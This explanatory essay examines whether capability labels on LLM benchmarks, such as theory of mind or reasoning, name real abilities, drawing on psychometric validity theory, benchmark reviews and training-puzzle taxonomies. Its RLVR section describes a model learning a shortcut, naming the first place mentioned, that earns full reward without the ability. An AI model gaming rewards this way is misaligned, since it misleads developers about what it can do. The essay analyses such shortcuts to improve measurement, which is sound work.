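# Do Capability Labels on AI Benchmarks Name the Abilities That Training Produces?

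## What does it mean to say that a benchmark measures an ability?

A benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use benchmarks to compare models and report progress. They usually give each benchmark a capability label, which is the name of an ability such as reasoning or metacognition (knowledge of one's own knowledge). Developers put the same labels on training tasks, so one word may describe both what a model practised and what people take its score to show. The accuracy of a label depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the unobservable property that its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed this idea in the 1950s, and machine-learning researchers have only recently begun to use it.

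Suppose a model reads a short story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to a cupboard while she is away. Asked where Anna will look first when she comes back, the model answers "in the drawer". This is correct, because Anna did not see the move and still believes the keys are where she left them. Suppose also that a benchmark holds 200 such stories, that the model gets 90 per cent of them right, and that its developer reports 90 per cent on "theory of mind", the psychologists' name for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Getting from the answer about the drawer to a claim about that ability takes several inferences, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

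### From one story to an ability

Even the scoring involves a judgement. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3 per cent scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored solution, and 21.1 per cent required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult. Under a strict matching rule, a model that responds to Anna's story with "she'd try where she left them" gets no point.

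The score is then an average over items. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, who treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, write it in terms of error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is a story, yᵢ is the stored solution, n is the number of stories, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. An error of 0.10 is a score of 90 per cent. They give three conditions that together are enough to infer the model's expected error on new stories of the same kind from this number: the items are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one population of stories, and there are enough of them. With 200 stories and 90 per cent correct, sampling alone leaves a margin of error of about four points on either side, so another model that scores 88 per cent may be no worse. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues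 reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for such comparisons. Independence is harder to ensure. LLMs train on vast amounts of text in which stories about moved objects are common, so a model may have memorised the answer.

If all three conditions hold, the developer knows how the model will do on more stories from the same source, but not yet how it will do on stories from other sources. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an example from image recognition, the ImageNet benchmark, in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, well-known models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Similarly, with stories like Anna's, a score of 90 per cent might not hold on the next set, even if model A still does better than model B.

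Inferring an ability from a score is a longer step. An ability here means a disposition to succeed across the whole range of tasks that a stated definition covers, including tasks nobody has written down. Theory of mind as defined above covers lies, hints, wishes and misunderstandings, in conversation as well as in stories, so 200 stories about moved objects sample only a small part of it. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) calls this threat construct underrepresentation. The opposite threat is that the score also reflects things outside the construct. Messick calls one form of this construct-irrelevant easiness, in which clues in the items let some test-takers answer correctly without the ability. If every story mentions the original hiding place first, and that place is always the solution, a model can score 100 per cent by naming the first place in the text. This is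 a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without using the ability the task was meant to require. Another form is irrelevant difficulty, as when a model understands the story about Anna but fails on the answer format.

Two models with identical scores may have achieved them in different ways, and only one of those ways may work outside the test. This is the main reason nobody can infer an ability directly from a score. Often there is also no agreed range to compare the score with. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of the benchmark articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested.

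A capability label also leads people to expect certain behaviour outside the test. A company that reads "theory of mind: 90 per cent" may expect its customer-service model to notice that a caller has not heard about a price change. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people read such words as they would for another person, and assume that the model has related capabilities too. A good deal of background knowledge about children supports that assumption for a child who passes the test with the keys, but someone has to check whether it holds for a model.

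### The grouping, naming and training claims

Anyone who says that a set of benchmarks measures theory of mind, and that training on such tasks improves it, is making three claims. The grouping claim is that tasks under one label share something that other tasks lack. The naming claim is that this shared feature is the ability the label names. The training claim is that training on the labelled tasks improves that ability and not only the score.

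Suppose that five theory-of-mind benchmarks rank twenty models in nearly the same order, and that arithmetic benchmarks rank them differently. Tests with the same label agree (convergence), and they agree more closely than tests with different labels do (discrimination), which supports the grouping claim. But suppose all five theory-of-mind benchmarks use short English stories in which someone moves an object and the model must choose between two places. Careful reading of short narratives would produce the same agreement, and so would a habit of naming the first place mentioned. Agreement that comes from a shared format or scoring rule is a method effect, and here it would leave the grouping claim intact but give no support to the naming claim. A small change to the story helps to separate the explanations. If Anna watches through the window while Ben moves the keys from the drawer to the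 cupboard, she will look in the cupboard, but a model with the first-place habit will still answer "the drawer".

Suppose the naming claim also holds. Among the models on the market, those with high scores also handle the window, lies and hints. A developer then decides to train a new model on stories of this kind. The usual method when a program can check the answers is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

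RLVR repeats the same steps over thousands of prompts. The developer gives the model a prompt, here a story and its question. The model produces several answers, say eight, which differ because it draws each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A checking program compares each final answer with the stored solution and gives a reward of 1 for "the drawer" and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make rewarded answers more probable. A common variant compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of -0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that story.

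In this basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the update strengthens whatever method produced a correct one. If the developer generated the training stories from a template that always mentions the right place first, naming the first place earns full reward every time. The model may go from 90 to 99 per cent on the benchmark and do no better, or even worse, when Anna stands at the window. In that case, the training claim is false of this model, even though the naming claim was true of earlier models.

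Educational testers face the same problem when pupils are coached for a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recall a distinction between two effects of coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual functioning in school as well as the test score, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning. If it improves test-taking but not schoolwork, a test whose scores rise with the coaching is a poor measure. By this reasoning, when training raises a benchmark score without teaching the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, the result also counts against the benchmark, because it reveals a way to score high that the untrained models had not happened to use. A training set might still teach an ability that its own benchmark measures badly, but nobody could learn of that success from the benchmark.

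The developer needs to look for transfer, which is improvement on tasks that were not part of the training. Near transfer is to similar tasks (new stories with boxes and baskets), and far transfer is to dissimilar ones (a negotiation in which one party hasn't heard a piece of news). Even real transfer doesn't settle whether the model learned anything new, because training may work by elicitation, making the model more reliable at what it could already do. A model that solved Anna's story in three attempts out of ten and now solves it in nine may have learned nothing new about beliefs. That may not matter to someone who wants to deploy the model. On the definition of ability given above, greater reliability counts as a gain in theory of mind only if it extends over the range that the definition covers.

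### Three accounts of validity

What counts as evidence that capability labels name the abilities training produces depends on what we mean by validity. Freiesleben compares three accounts of validity from the philosophy of psychological testing and asks how each would apply to a benchmark for reasoning.

The oldest account is Cronbach and Meehl's. Most psychological properties have no accepted standard against which to check a test, and anxiety is an example. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct, or postulated attribute, gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things one can observe. They call the whole system of laws a nomological network, and a test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. In their invented example, test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have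 failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together.) That result alone could mean that X measures academic ambition. But X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together these results make ambition an unlikely explanation and anxiety a good one, though they don't prove that X measures anxiety.

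The network can sometimes provide a rough estimate of how much of the variation in test scores reflects the ability. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, but that a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36 per cent is relevant. The relevant share would then be between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range but more informative than just calling the test "valid".

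For a reasoning benchmark, Freiesleben turns this into a four-step procedure. Researchers write down the network before they write any items. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities that divides reasoning into narrower tasks and describes how it should relate to other capabilities. Next, they build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or judging a syllogism. Then they define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the task scores and compute correlations across many models. Reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Finally, they deal with any mismatches between the results and the network. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, the fault may be in the tests, the network or both, and the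 data don't show which. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature.

Messick instead treated validity as a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane turned this idea into a procedure. The evaluator lays out the argument from test responses to the proposed interpretation or use, states every assumption, and then judges whether the assumptions are plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka abbreviate this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with the assumptions A.

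Suppose a firm wants to use a reasoning score to choose a model for filling in tax forms. On this account, the firm or the benchmark's makers would have to argue that the items were not in the training data, that other reasoning benchmarks give similar results, that the items represent reasoning as some stated theory describes it, and that models with higher scores fill in tax forms better. If any of these assumptions lacks support, they have to narrow the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka do this for ImageNet, giving up the claim about absolute error rates in image classification and keeping the one about rankings.

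The third and strictest account comes from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), who hold in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are then irrelevant to validity, and validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores. In *The end of construct validity*, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009) describe validity as an instrument's sensitivity to variation in the attribute it targets, and say that this is what working researchers usually mean by the word. On this account, a reasoning benchmark would be valid only if models had something that deserved the name reasoning and differences in it caused the differences in score. If researchers could weaken that ability in one model without affecting its reading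 or arithmetic, the model's reasoning score should drop.

Freiesleben thinks the causal demand is too strict for LLM research. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to show behaviour that resembles reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. He considers it too restrictive to stop talking about model capabilities altogether, because people find such talk useful for describing and predicting what models do. If a capability is instead identified with the behaviour itself, the causal account fails, since success on theory-of-mind tasks does not cause success on reasoning tasks. That leaves a web of statistical relations much like Cronbach and Meehl's.

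He objects that Messick and Kane give little help with the question of what reasoning is, because their account concentrates on what follows from a score, including ethics and consequences, and leaves the construct itself vague. He notes that Kane himself holds that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need the support of a nomological network.

A defender of the argument-based account has a good reply to Freiesleben, drawn largely from his own work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which he wrote with Zezulka, adopts Kane's framework and makes a theory of the construct one of the conditions for any inference about a capability. The network then becomes a premise in the argument rather than an alternative to it. Freiesleben accepts that the accounts can complement each other, so the disagreement is mostly about where to begin. He would begin with meaning, because it is still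 unsettled what "reasoning" means in a model. But a user who only wants to know which model to buy for tax forms can get a sound answer from Kane's approach by testing the models on tax forms, without settling what reasoning is.

Borsboom, a causal theorist, has objected that correlations are not enough, whatever their size. The objection is stronger for LLMs than for people, because larger models with more training tend to be better at nearly everything. We would therefore expect a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory even if neither benchmark measured what its label names. Freiesleben answers that causal structures, if they exist, will produce systematic correlations, so a fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. That seems right, but many bad benchmarks would also meet this condition, so meeting it is weak evidence. The informative links are the ones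 that could fail, such as the expected independence of reasoning from emotional intelligence. A defender of Borsboom can also weaken the requirement that the ability exist, by making the causal claim about differences between models rather than about a reasoning module inside any one of them. Researchers can also alter a model's internals and rerun the test, which they can hardly do with people.

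The network account also has a practical weakness. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists carried out the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Freiesleben responds to worries about thin networks by arguing that testing the same people on many constructs is hard, whereas running one more benchmark on the same models is easy. More benchmarks would provide more data, but they would not produce agreement about the network, and Cronbach and Meehl themselves say that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same one. If one laboratory takes theory of mind to mean predicting where people will look, and another also includes tact, the same correlations can convince the first laboratory but not the second.

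Freiesleben's preference looks sound for the grouping claim, since that claim is about patterns of agreement. The training claim is about what an intervention changed, and correlations between existing models cannot show that, however many benchmarks are included. Cronbach and Meehl's list of evidence also includes group differences, observation of how people arrive at their answers, and retests after an experimental intervention, which they rate above retests after uncontrolled experience. Freiesleben's four steps rely on correlations across a leaderboard and include no such experiment. For the model that trained on Anna's story, the experiment would be to test it before and after that training, first on the version with the window and then on tasks without hidden objects.

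## Where do capability labels come from?

Anna's story counts as a theory-of-mind item only because somebody filed it under that name. That person may be the author of the test, a curator sorting other people's tests, a theorist who borrows categories from human psychology, or an engineer who builds puzzles for training. As a rule they choose the label by looking at the task, not at how models behave on it. (Statisticians can also work in the opposite direction and name a factor after computing it from models' scores, which raises problems of its own.)

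### Authors who name their own tests

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, to show what a benchmark's author has to decide. They describe the phenomenon as "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task as giving short answers to the problems, and the score as the share of answers that match exactly. To solve a problem, a model has to read a paragraph, pick out the numbers that matter, put the steps in order and calculate correctly. The label refers to the ordering of steps, but the same problems could have been labeled a test of reading comprehension or arithmetic.

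The review by Bean and colleagues gives a broad picture of how carefully authors choose these names. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" cut these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that weren't about LLM capabilities, reported no benchmark results, or needed audio or video. The 29 experts went through the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. Each article went to one expert, who coded it using a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon, the task, the scoring and the claims. A second expert repeated the work for 46 of the articles. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few points in the results mean little.

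Reasoning alone was the target of 18.5 per cent of the benchmarks. Most articles defined their target, but experts judged nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. For 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks, the articles treated the target as a composite of several abilities. The reviewers recommend measuring each of these abilities separately.

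Fewer articles gave evidence of construct validity than gave definitions. The reviewers found some evidence in 53.4 per cent of the articles, but they counted generously, including authors who suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2 per cent compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is the comparison most needed to support the grouping claim.

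Even a clear definition can leave out an important part of an ability. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory Trace Card* that the problem starts before measurement, when researchers test a social ability without stating a theory of what it consists of. Psychologists commonly divide theory of mind into a cognitive part (working out what others believe, know and intend) and an affective part (understanding what they feel). Most tests for language models use stories like Anna's, in which a character holds a false belief, and so test only the cognitive part. Similarly, empathy benchmarks mostly score whether a model recognises an emotion or responds in a matching tone, whereas psychologists distinguish recognising emotion from wanting to help. A model that mirrors a user's distress could therefore score as well as one that responds with calm support.

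They propose adding a short document, the Theory Trace Card, to a benchmark or an evaluation. It records the definition of the ability, the theory behind it, which components the test exercises and how, how to interpret the scores, and the limits of that interpretation. The card for 200 stories about moved keys might record that the test relies on the two-part account of theory of mind and covers only the cognitive part, and within it only false beliefs about location. It might add that the tasks require a choice between two places and that the scores support no conclusions about feelings or tact. Either the benchmark's makers or an outside auditor can write the card, and they don't need to agree on one theory first.

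Such a card seems useful and easy to produce. A company choosing a customer-service model would learn from it that nobody had tested the model on upset customers. But the card only documents what a test is meant to measure and is not evidence that the test measures it. A model that habitually names the first place mentioned would earn the same score with or without the card, and the card would still list "false beliefs" as the component that the stories exercise.

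### Curators who sort many tests

Large collections of tests need some kind of index. In HELM, a broad evaluation suite, curators group some tests as "targeted evaluations" of a particular skill or risk. In BIG-bench, a collection of tasks from many contributors, each task has keywords.

Nous Research's *Open Reasoning Tasks*, a small list, shows how loosely keywords can describe tasks. It gives each task several tags. "Analogical Problem Solving" has the tags problem solving, analogical reasoning, creative thinking, interdisciplinary application and systems thinking. "Analogy Creation" has creative thinking, abstract reasoning, conceptual mapping, communication and explanatory skills. Both also have the tag "synthetic". Selecting tasks by the tag "analogical reasoning" would find the first and miss the second, although both are about analogies. Having this many tags per task also makes it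 hard to say what result would show that a tag was wrong.

The alternative is to give each item a single label. *VisualPuzzles* (2025) sorts picture puzzles into five categories: algorithmic, analogical, deductive, inductive and spatial reasoning. Under its guidelines, annotators pick the category that best describes the primary type of reasoning a puzzle requires. But if a shape makes a quarter turn from one frame to the next, the solver has to infer the rule, which is inductive, and then turn the shape mentally, which is spatial. The annotator has to leave out one of the two, so either the "inductive reasoning" score will partly reflect spatial skill or the "spatial reasoning" score will partly reflect inductive skill. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) sorts 18 toy games into four capability groups by their primary demand, and acknowledges that a planning game may also require perception and a spatial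 game may also require satisfying constraints.

Annotators judge a task's primary demand by what seems hardest to a person, so they can agree perfectly and still be wrong about what is hardest for models. For example, a puzzle might require finding a rule and rotating a shape. If models find the rule easily but often fail to rotate the shape, their scores on the puzzle depend mainly on spatial ability, even if every annotator chose rule-finding as the primary demand.

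### Engineers who label training puzzles

When a developer trains a model on puzzles, the label also becomes a prediction about what the model will learn. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of puzzle generators for RLVR, intended for both training and testing. Each generator is a program that produces unlimited new puzzles at adjustable difficulty and comes with a checker for the answers. The researchers write that their categories mirror the abstractions people rely on when they solve problems, and that the taxonomy lets practitioners target specific abilities.

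Their overview lists 102 generators under ten headings. Algorithms is the largest group with 32, while games has 18, cognition 14 and logic 7. The rest fall under algebra, arithmetic, code, geometry, graphs and induction. Some headings name a subject (geometry), one names a pastime (games), and others name something like an ability (logic, induction, cognition). The same puzzle can easily fit under both a subject heading and an ability heading.

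The overview describes cognition as finding and applying transformations and rules from examples. That fits the ARC puzzles in the group, in which the solver sees a few pairs of number grids and must apply the same change to a new one. It fits figlet_font, another task in the group, much less well. There the model has to read a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, such as MELISSA in the paper's example, and the task includes no examples to learn a rule from. The cognition group also includes a puzzle about family relationships and one about rotating a coloured cube.

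The boundary between logic and games is no clearer. The example for logic is a puzzle about an island where sages always tell the truth and fools always lie. Zoey says that Riley is a fool. Riley says that Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool and Riley's statement would have to be false, but it would be true because Zoey would be a sage. So Zoey is a fool and Riley is a sage. The example for games is a 4 × 4 sudoku, in which every row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The top left block already contains a 4 and a 3, so its two empty cells take 1 and 2. One of those cells is in a column that already has a 1, so it must be 2. In both puzzles, the solver rules out assignments that contradict the conditions. The puzzles look different, and people play sudoku for fun, but neither difference is an obvious reason to expect a model to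 use different abilities to solve them.

Stojanovski and colleagues do not apply their labels consistently. They give eleven worked examples with a category for each, and at least three of these categories differ from those in their overview. Complex arithmetic is under algebra in the examples but under arithmetic in the overview. Prime factorisation is under arithmetic in the examples but under algorithms in the overview. A task about which objects set off a detector is under induction in the examples, but the overview lists only two other tasks in that category.

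Other builders sort the same puzzles differently again. *KORGym* (2025), a platform of games for testing LLMs, describes its sudoku as an evaluation of logical reasoning. The Enigmata test set, whose 1,901 puzzles *SAT-RL* (2026) lists by category, has sudoku under "Grid", which describes the layout, and Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, under "Arithmetic". *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026), a study of training methods, takes Countdown from Reasoning Gym and calls it a logic reasoning task. Some labels are more stable, and all three of Reasoning Gym, Enigmata and *Sequential Beats Joint* class puzzles about truth-tellers and liars as logic. So there is some shared understanding of what a logic puzzle looks like, but two papers that claim training on "logic" improved a model may be referring to quite different sets of puzzles.

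Stojanovski and colleagues report no test of whether their categories match separate abilities. They don't ask, for example, whether models that do well on one cognition puzzle also do well on the others. Their training results offer only indirect evidence, and hardly suggest that the abilities are separate, since models trained on one category often improved on others. The categories work well enough for finding a certain type of puzzle, but evidence about separate abilities would have to come from elsewhere.

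### Taxonomies from human psychology

Theorists who borrow from psychology have more evidence for their categories, because psychologists have long tested them, though in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper makes this measurable with Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben would also use to build his network for reasoning. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has written several of the standard accounts of the theory, is a co-author.

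They adapt the theory into ten broad domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each domain divides into narrower abilities, and each narrow ability comes with tasks modelled on tests for people. A task takes its label from the human test it resembles, so if psychologists use a certain kind of task to measure induction in people, a similar task is taken to measure induction in the model. They argue that narrow tests are better than general ones, which a system might pass by using other strengths to compensate for a weakness. They supply specifications, not a fixed dataset, and anyone can assess a model by hand or add the best tests available at the time.

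The total is the sum of the domain scores, each worth up to 10 per cent. General knowledge, for example, is split into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 per cent each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got the full 10 points in mathematics and 10 in reading and writing, 7 in on-the-spot reasoning, and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

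The paper weights its ten domains equally to favour breadth, not on the basis of any measurement of how much each one matters. Leaving out memory storage and spreading its weight over the other nine domains would raise GPT-5's score to about 63 per cent. The total also hides how a system's scores vary across domains, a profile the paper calls jagged. A system with full marks in five domains and none in the other five would score 50 per cent, as would one with half marks in all ten.

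*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, avoids a total and names ten faculties instead. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues derived the faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and an appendix breaks each one down into specific abilities.

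They ask for tasks that isolate one faculty, stay private so that no model can train on them, have been checked by an independent party, and vary in difficulty and format. Varying the format guards against method effects, in which scores partly reflect how a faculty is tested. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then takes the same tests under the same conditions. For each faculty, the evaluator computes an overall score for each person and for the AI system, and reports the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. If 600 out of 1,000 adults do worse than the system on the memory tasks, it is at the 60th percentile for memory. The scores can be plain averages or come from item response theory, which uses statistical models to estimate the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together.

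A profile like this is more informative than a single total score, but it still averages within each faculty. Social cognition, for example, includes theory of mind, negotiation, persuasion and deception, and a system could reach a high percentile through persuasion alone.

The two frameworks draw on overlapping research and still put several abilities in different places:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
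|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | On-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition |
| Planning | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Working memory | A domain of its own | Executive functions |
| Mathematics | A domain of its own | Split between reasoning and problem solving |
| Metacognition | Not among the ten domains | A faculty of its own |
| Speed | A domain of its own | Measured separately, not a faculty |

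A model that gets better at stories like Anna's has therefore improved at reasoning under one framework, but under the other it has improved at social cognition and its reasoning score stays the same. Neither framework is necessarily wrong, since any taxonomy has to draw lines somewhere, but the disagreement means that appealing to "human cognitive science" doesn't settle which label a task should get.

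The papers also differ in the validation they offer. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on evidence for the theory from tests of people. The theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables behind the correlations among many test scores. Since the late 1990s, the publishers of almost all major clinical intelligence tests have revised them to follow it. Burnell and colleagues claim less, calling their taxonomy a starting point and the ten faculties a hypothesis. They list construct validity among the sources of uncertainty in any score, and say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. The profiles they print are for hypothetical systems.

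They also think that existing benchmarks leave large gaps, which Google DeepMind tried to fill with a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the contest and its $200,000 prize fund. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026 to design tests for one of five abilities: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The two best entries in each track would receive $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each, with results due on June 1. In a contest like this, an entrant first picks a label, such as "metacognition", and then looks for a task that fits it. A month is probably enough to write good items and run them on several models, but it leaves little time to collect human baselines or check that a new test agrees with others in its track.

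### Do human categories carry over to models?

Part of the case for borrowing human categories is practical. Engineers, psychologists and regulators already share words such as planning and memory, and a scheme drawn up in advance shows what nobody has tested yet. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues complain that without one, benchmark makers mostly fix the failures of the previous benchmark, and the combined results never cover the whole ability. Human categories also come with well-tried tasks and with people to compare against. Psychologists have collected scores from many test-takers and checked which tests correlate, which almost nobody has done for labels such as "games" or "grid".

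Those test-takers were people, however, and the theory describes how people differ from one another. When factor analysts find an ability called induction, they have found that people who do better than others on one induction test also tend to do better on other induction tests, and less reliably on vocabulary tests. Language models differ from one another for other reasons, such as their size, the text they trained on and what their developers rewarded, so their scores may group differently even if the theory is entirely right about people.

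A single item can also make different demands on a person and a language model. A person repeating a list of digits has to hold it in mind after hearing it, so the length of list they can repeat indicates their working memory capacity, but a language model has the whole list in its input while it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues define on-the-spot reasoning as solving novel problems that learned habits and schemas alone can't solve. That describes an adult taking an unfamiliar test fairly well. But nobody outside the developer can easily tell which problems are novel to a model, and the same puzzle may test reasoning in one model and recall in another.

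Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for AI systems and that these systems will have abilities people lack. They also had to add a category for perceiving text directly, since people take in text only through sight or touch. They defend the taxonomy by saying that it concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. On that reading, a low score is informative wherever the category came from. If most adults can plan a sequence of steps and a system scores low on planning, the system has a weakness that will probably show up in use, unless the answer format caused the low score.

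High scores are harder to defend in this way. Burnell and colleagues write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, but a test that records only whether answers are right can't show how a system reached them. In people, decades of research with other tests, brain imaging and patients help to rule out such explanations. Researchers have to repeat that work for models, starting with whether scores on the tests under one heading correlate across models. This requires scores from many models on many tests. The totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 aren't enough, because any two tests will rank two models either the same way or the opposite way, unless there is a tie.

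## Do benchmarks with the same label agree about which models are better?

If the grouping claim is true of reasoning, reasoning benchmarks should rank a large group of models in roughly the same order, and benchmarks for other abilities should rank them differently. Researchers compare rankings rather than scores because a hard test and an easy one can give very different scores but still rank the models alike. Benchmarks can also agree because they share a format, and psychologists found a way to distinguish this from a shared ability long before language models existed.

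### Separating ability from format

Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test's scores depend on both the trait it measures and the method it uses. Someone who measures two traits by a single method can't tell whether a high correlation comes from the traits or from the method. Campbell and Fiske therefore propose measuring each of several traits by each of several methods and putting all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

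Suppose a researcher tests many models on two abilities, theory of mind and arithmetic. She tests each ability once with multiple-choice questions and once with open questions, where another language model grades the written answers. The four tests give six pairwise correlations, shown below with invented numbers.

| Pair of tests | If the labels are right | If format dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind in both formats | .75 | .25 |
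| Arithmetic in both formats | .70 | .30 |
| Both abilities, multiple choice | .35 | .75 |
| Both abilities, open questions | .30 | .70 |
| Multiple-choice theory of mind, open arithmetic | .20 | .15 |
| Open theory of mind, multiple-choice arithmetic | .20 | .15 |

If the labels are right, the two theory-of-mind tests should rank models similarly even though their formats differ. If format matters more than the labelled ability, a model's rank on the multiple-choice theory-of-mind test should predict its rank on multiple-choice arithmetic better than it predicts its rank on the open theory-of-mind questions. This could happen if some models tend to choose the first option, or if the grading model favours a particular writing style.

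Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first, convergence, requires two tests of the same trait by different methods to correlate well above zero. The other three concern discrimination. The correlation between two such tests must be higher than the correlation between tests that share neither trait nor method (.75 against .20 in the first column of numbers). It must also be higher than the correlation between tests of different traits by the same method (.75 against .35), a requirement the second column fails. Finally, with three or more traits, the pattern of correlations among them should be similar whatever the method. If all six correlations were around .70, the tests would converge but not discriminate.

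Many published tests failed when Campbell and Fiske applied these requirements. In data from 1934, classmates rated schoolchildren on courtesy and honesty, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated only .13. In an old test of social intelligence, the part on recognising people's mental states correlated .23 and .31 with two other parts but .47 with a vocabulary test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that such data gave no support to social intelligence as a separate dimension. A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with tests meant to measure something else.

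Whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the social-intelligence data so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary were the traits and the social or abstract content was the method. This time they found some validity for comprehension and vocabulary. Similarly, obeying an instruction about the answer format is part of the method in a reasoning benchmark, but it would be the trait in a benchmark for following instructions.

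### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

Nobody has built a full grid of AI benchmarks, with a test of every ability in every format. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sets out a grid for language models but excludes logic, arithmetic and code. There is also no validated reasoning test to compare a new one with. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares all the benchmarks under one label with one another and with those under every other label.

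They collected 56 benchmarks, mostly from the HELM suite and a review of safety tests. Seventeen test capabilities and are labelled reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation. The other 39 test safety and are labelled refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour. None is labelled theory of mind or metacognition, so of the three abilities of most interest here, the results bear directly only on reasoning.

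To assign the labels, Desai and colleagues first noted how the original paper described each benchmark's target. They used HELM's category where there was one and grouped the remaining descriptions by similarity. For example, they put one benchmark's "safety discrimination capabilities" and another's "content safety dataset" under safety detection. The resulting groups are broad. Reasoning includes school mathematics, law-school admission puzzles, and EntityMatching, in which the model decides whether two database records refer to the same thing. If the benchmarks in such a group disagreed about which models are better, the grouping might be at fault rather than any one benchmark.

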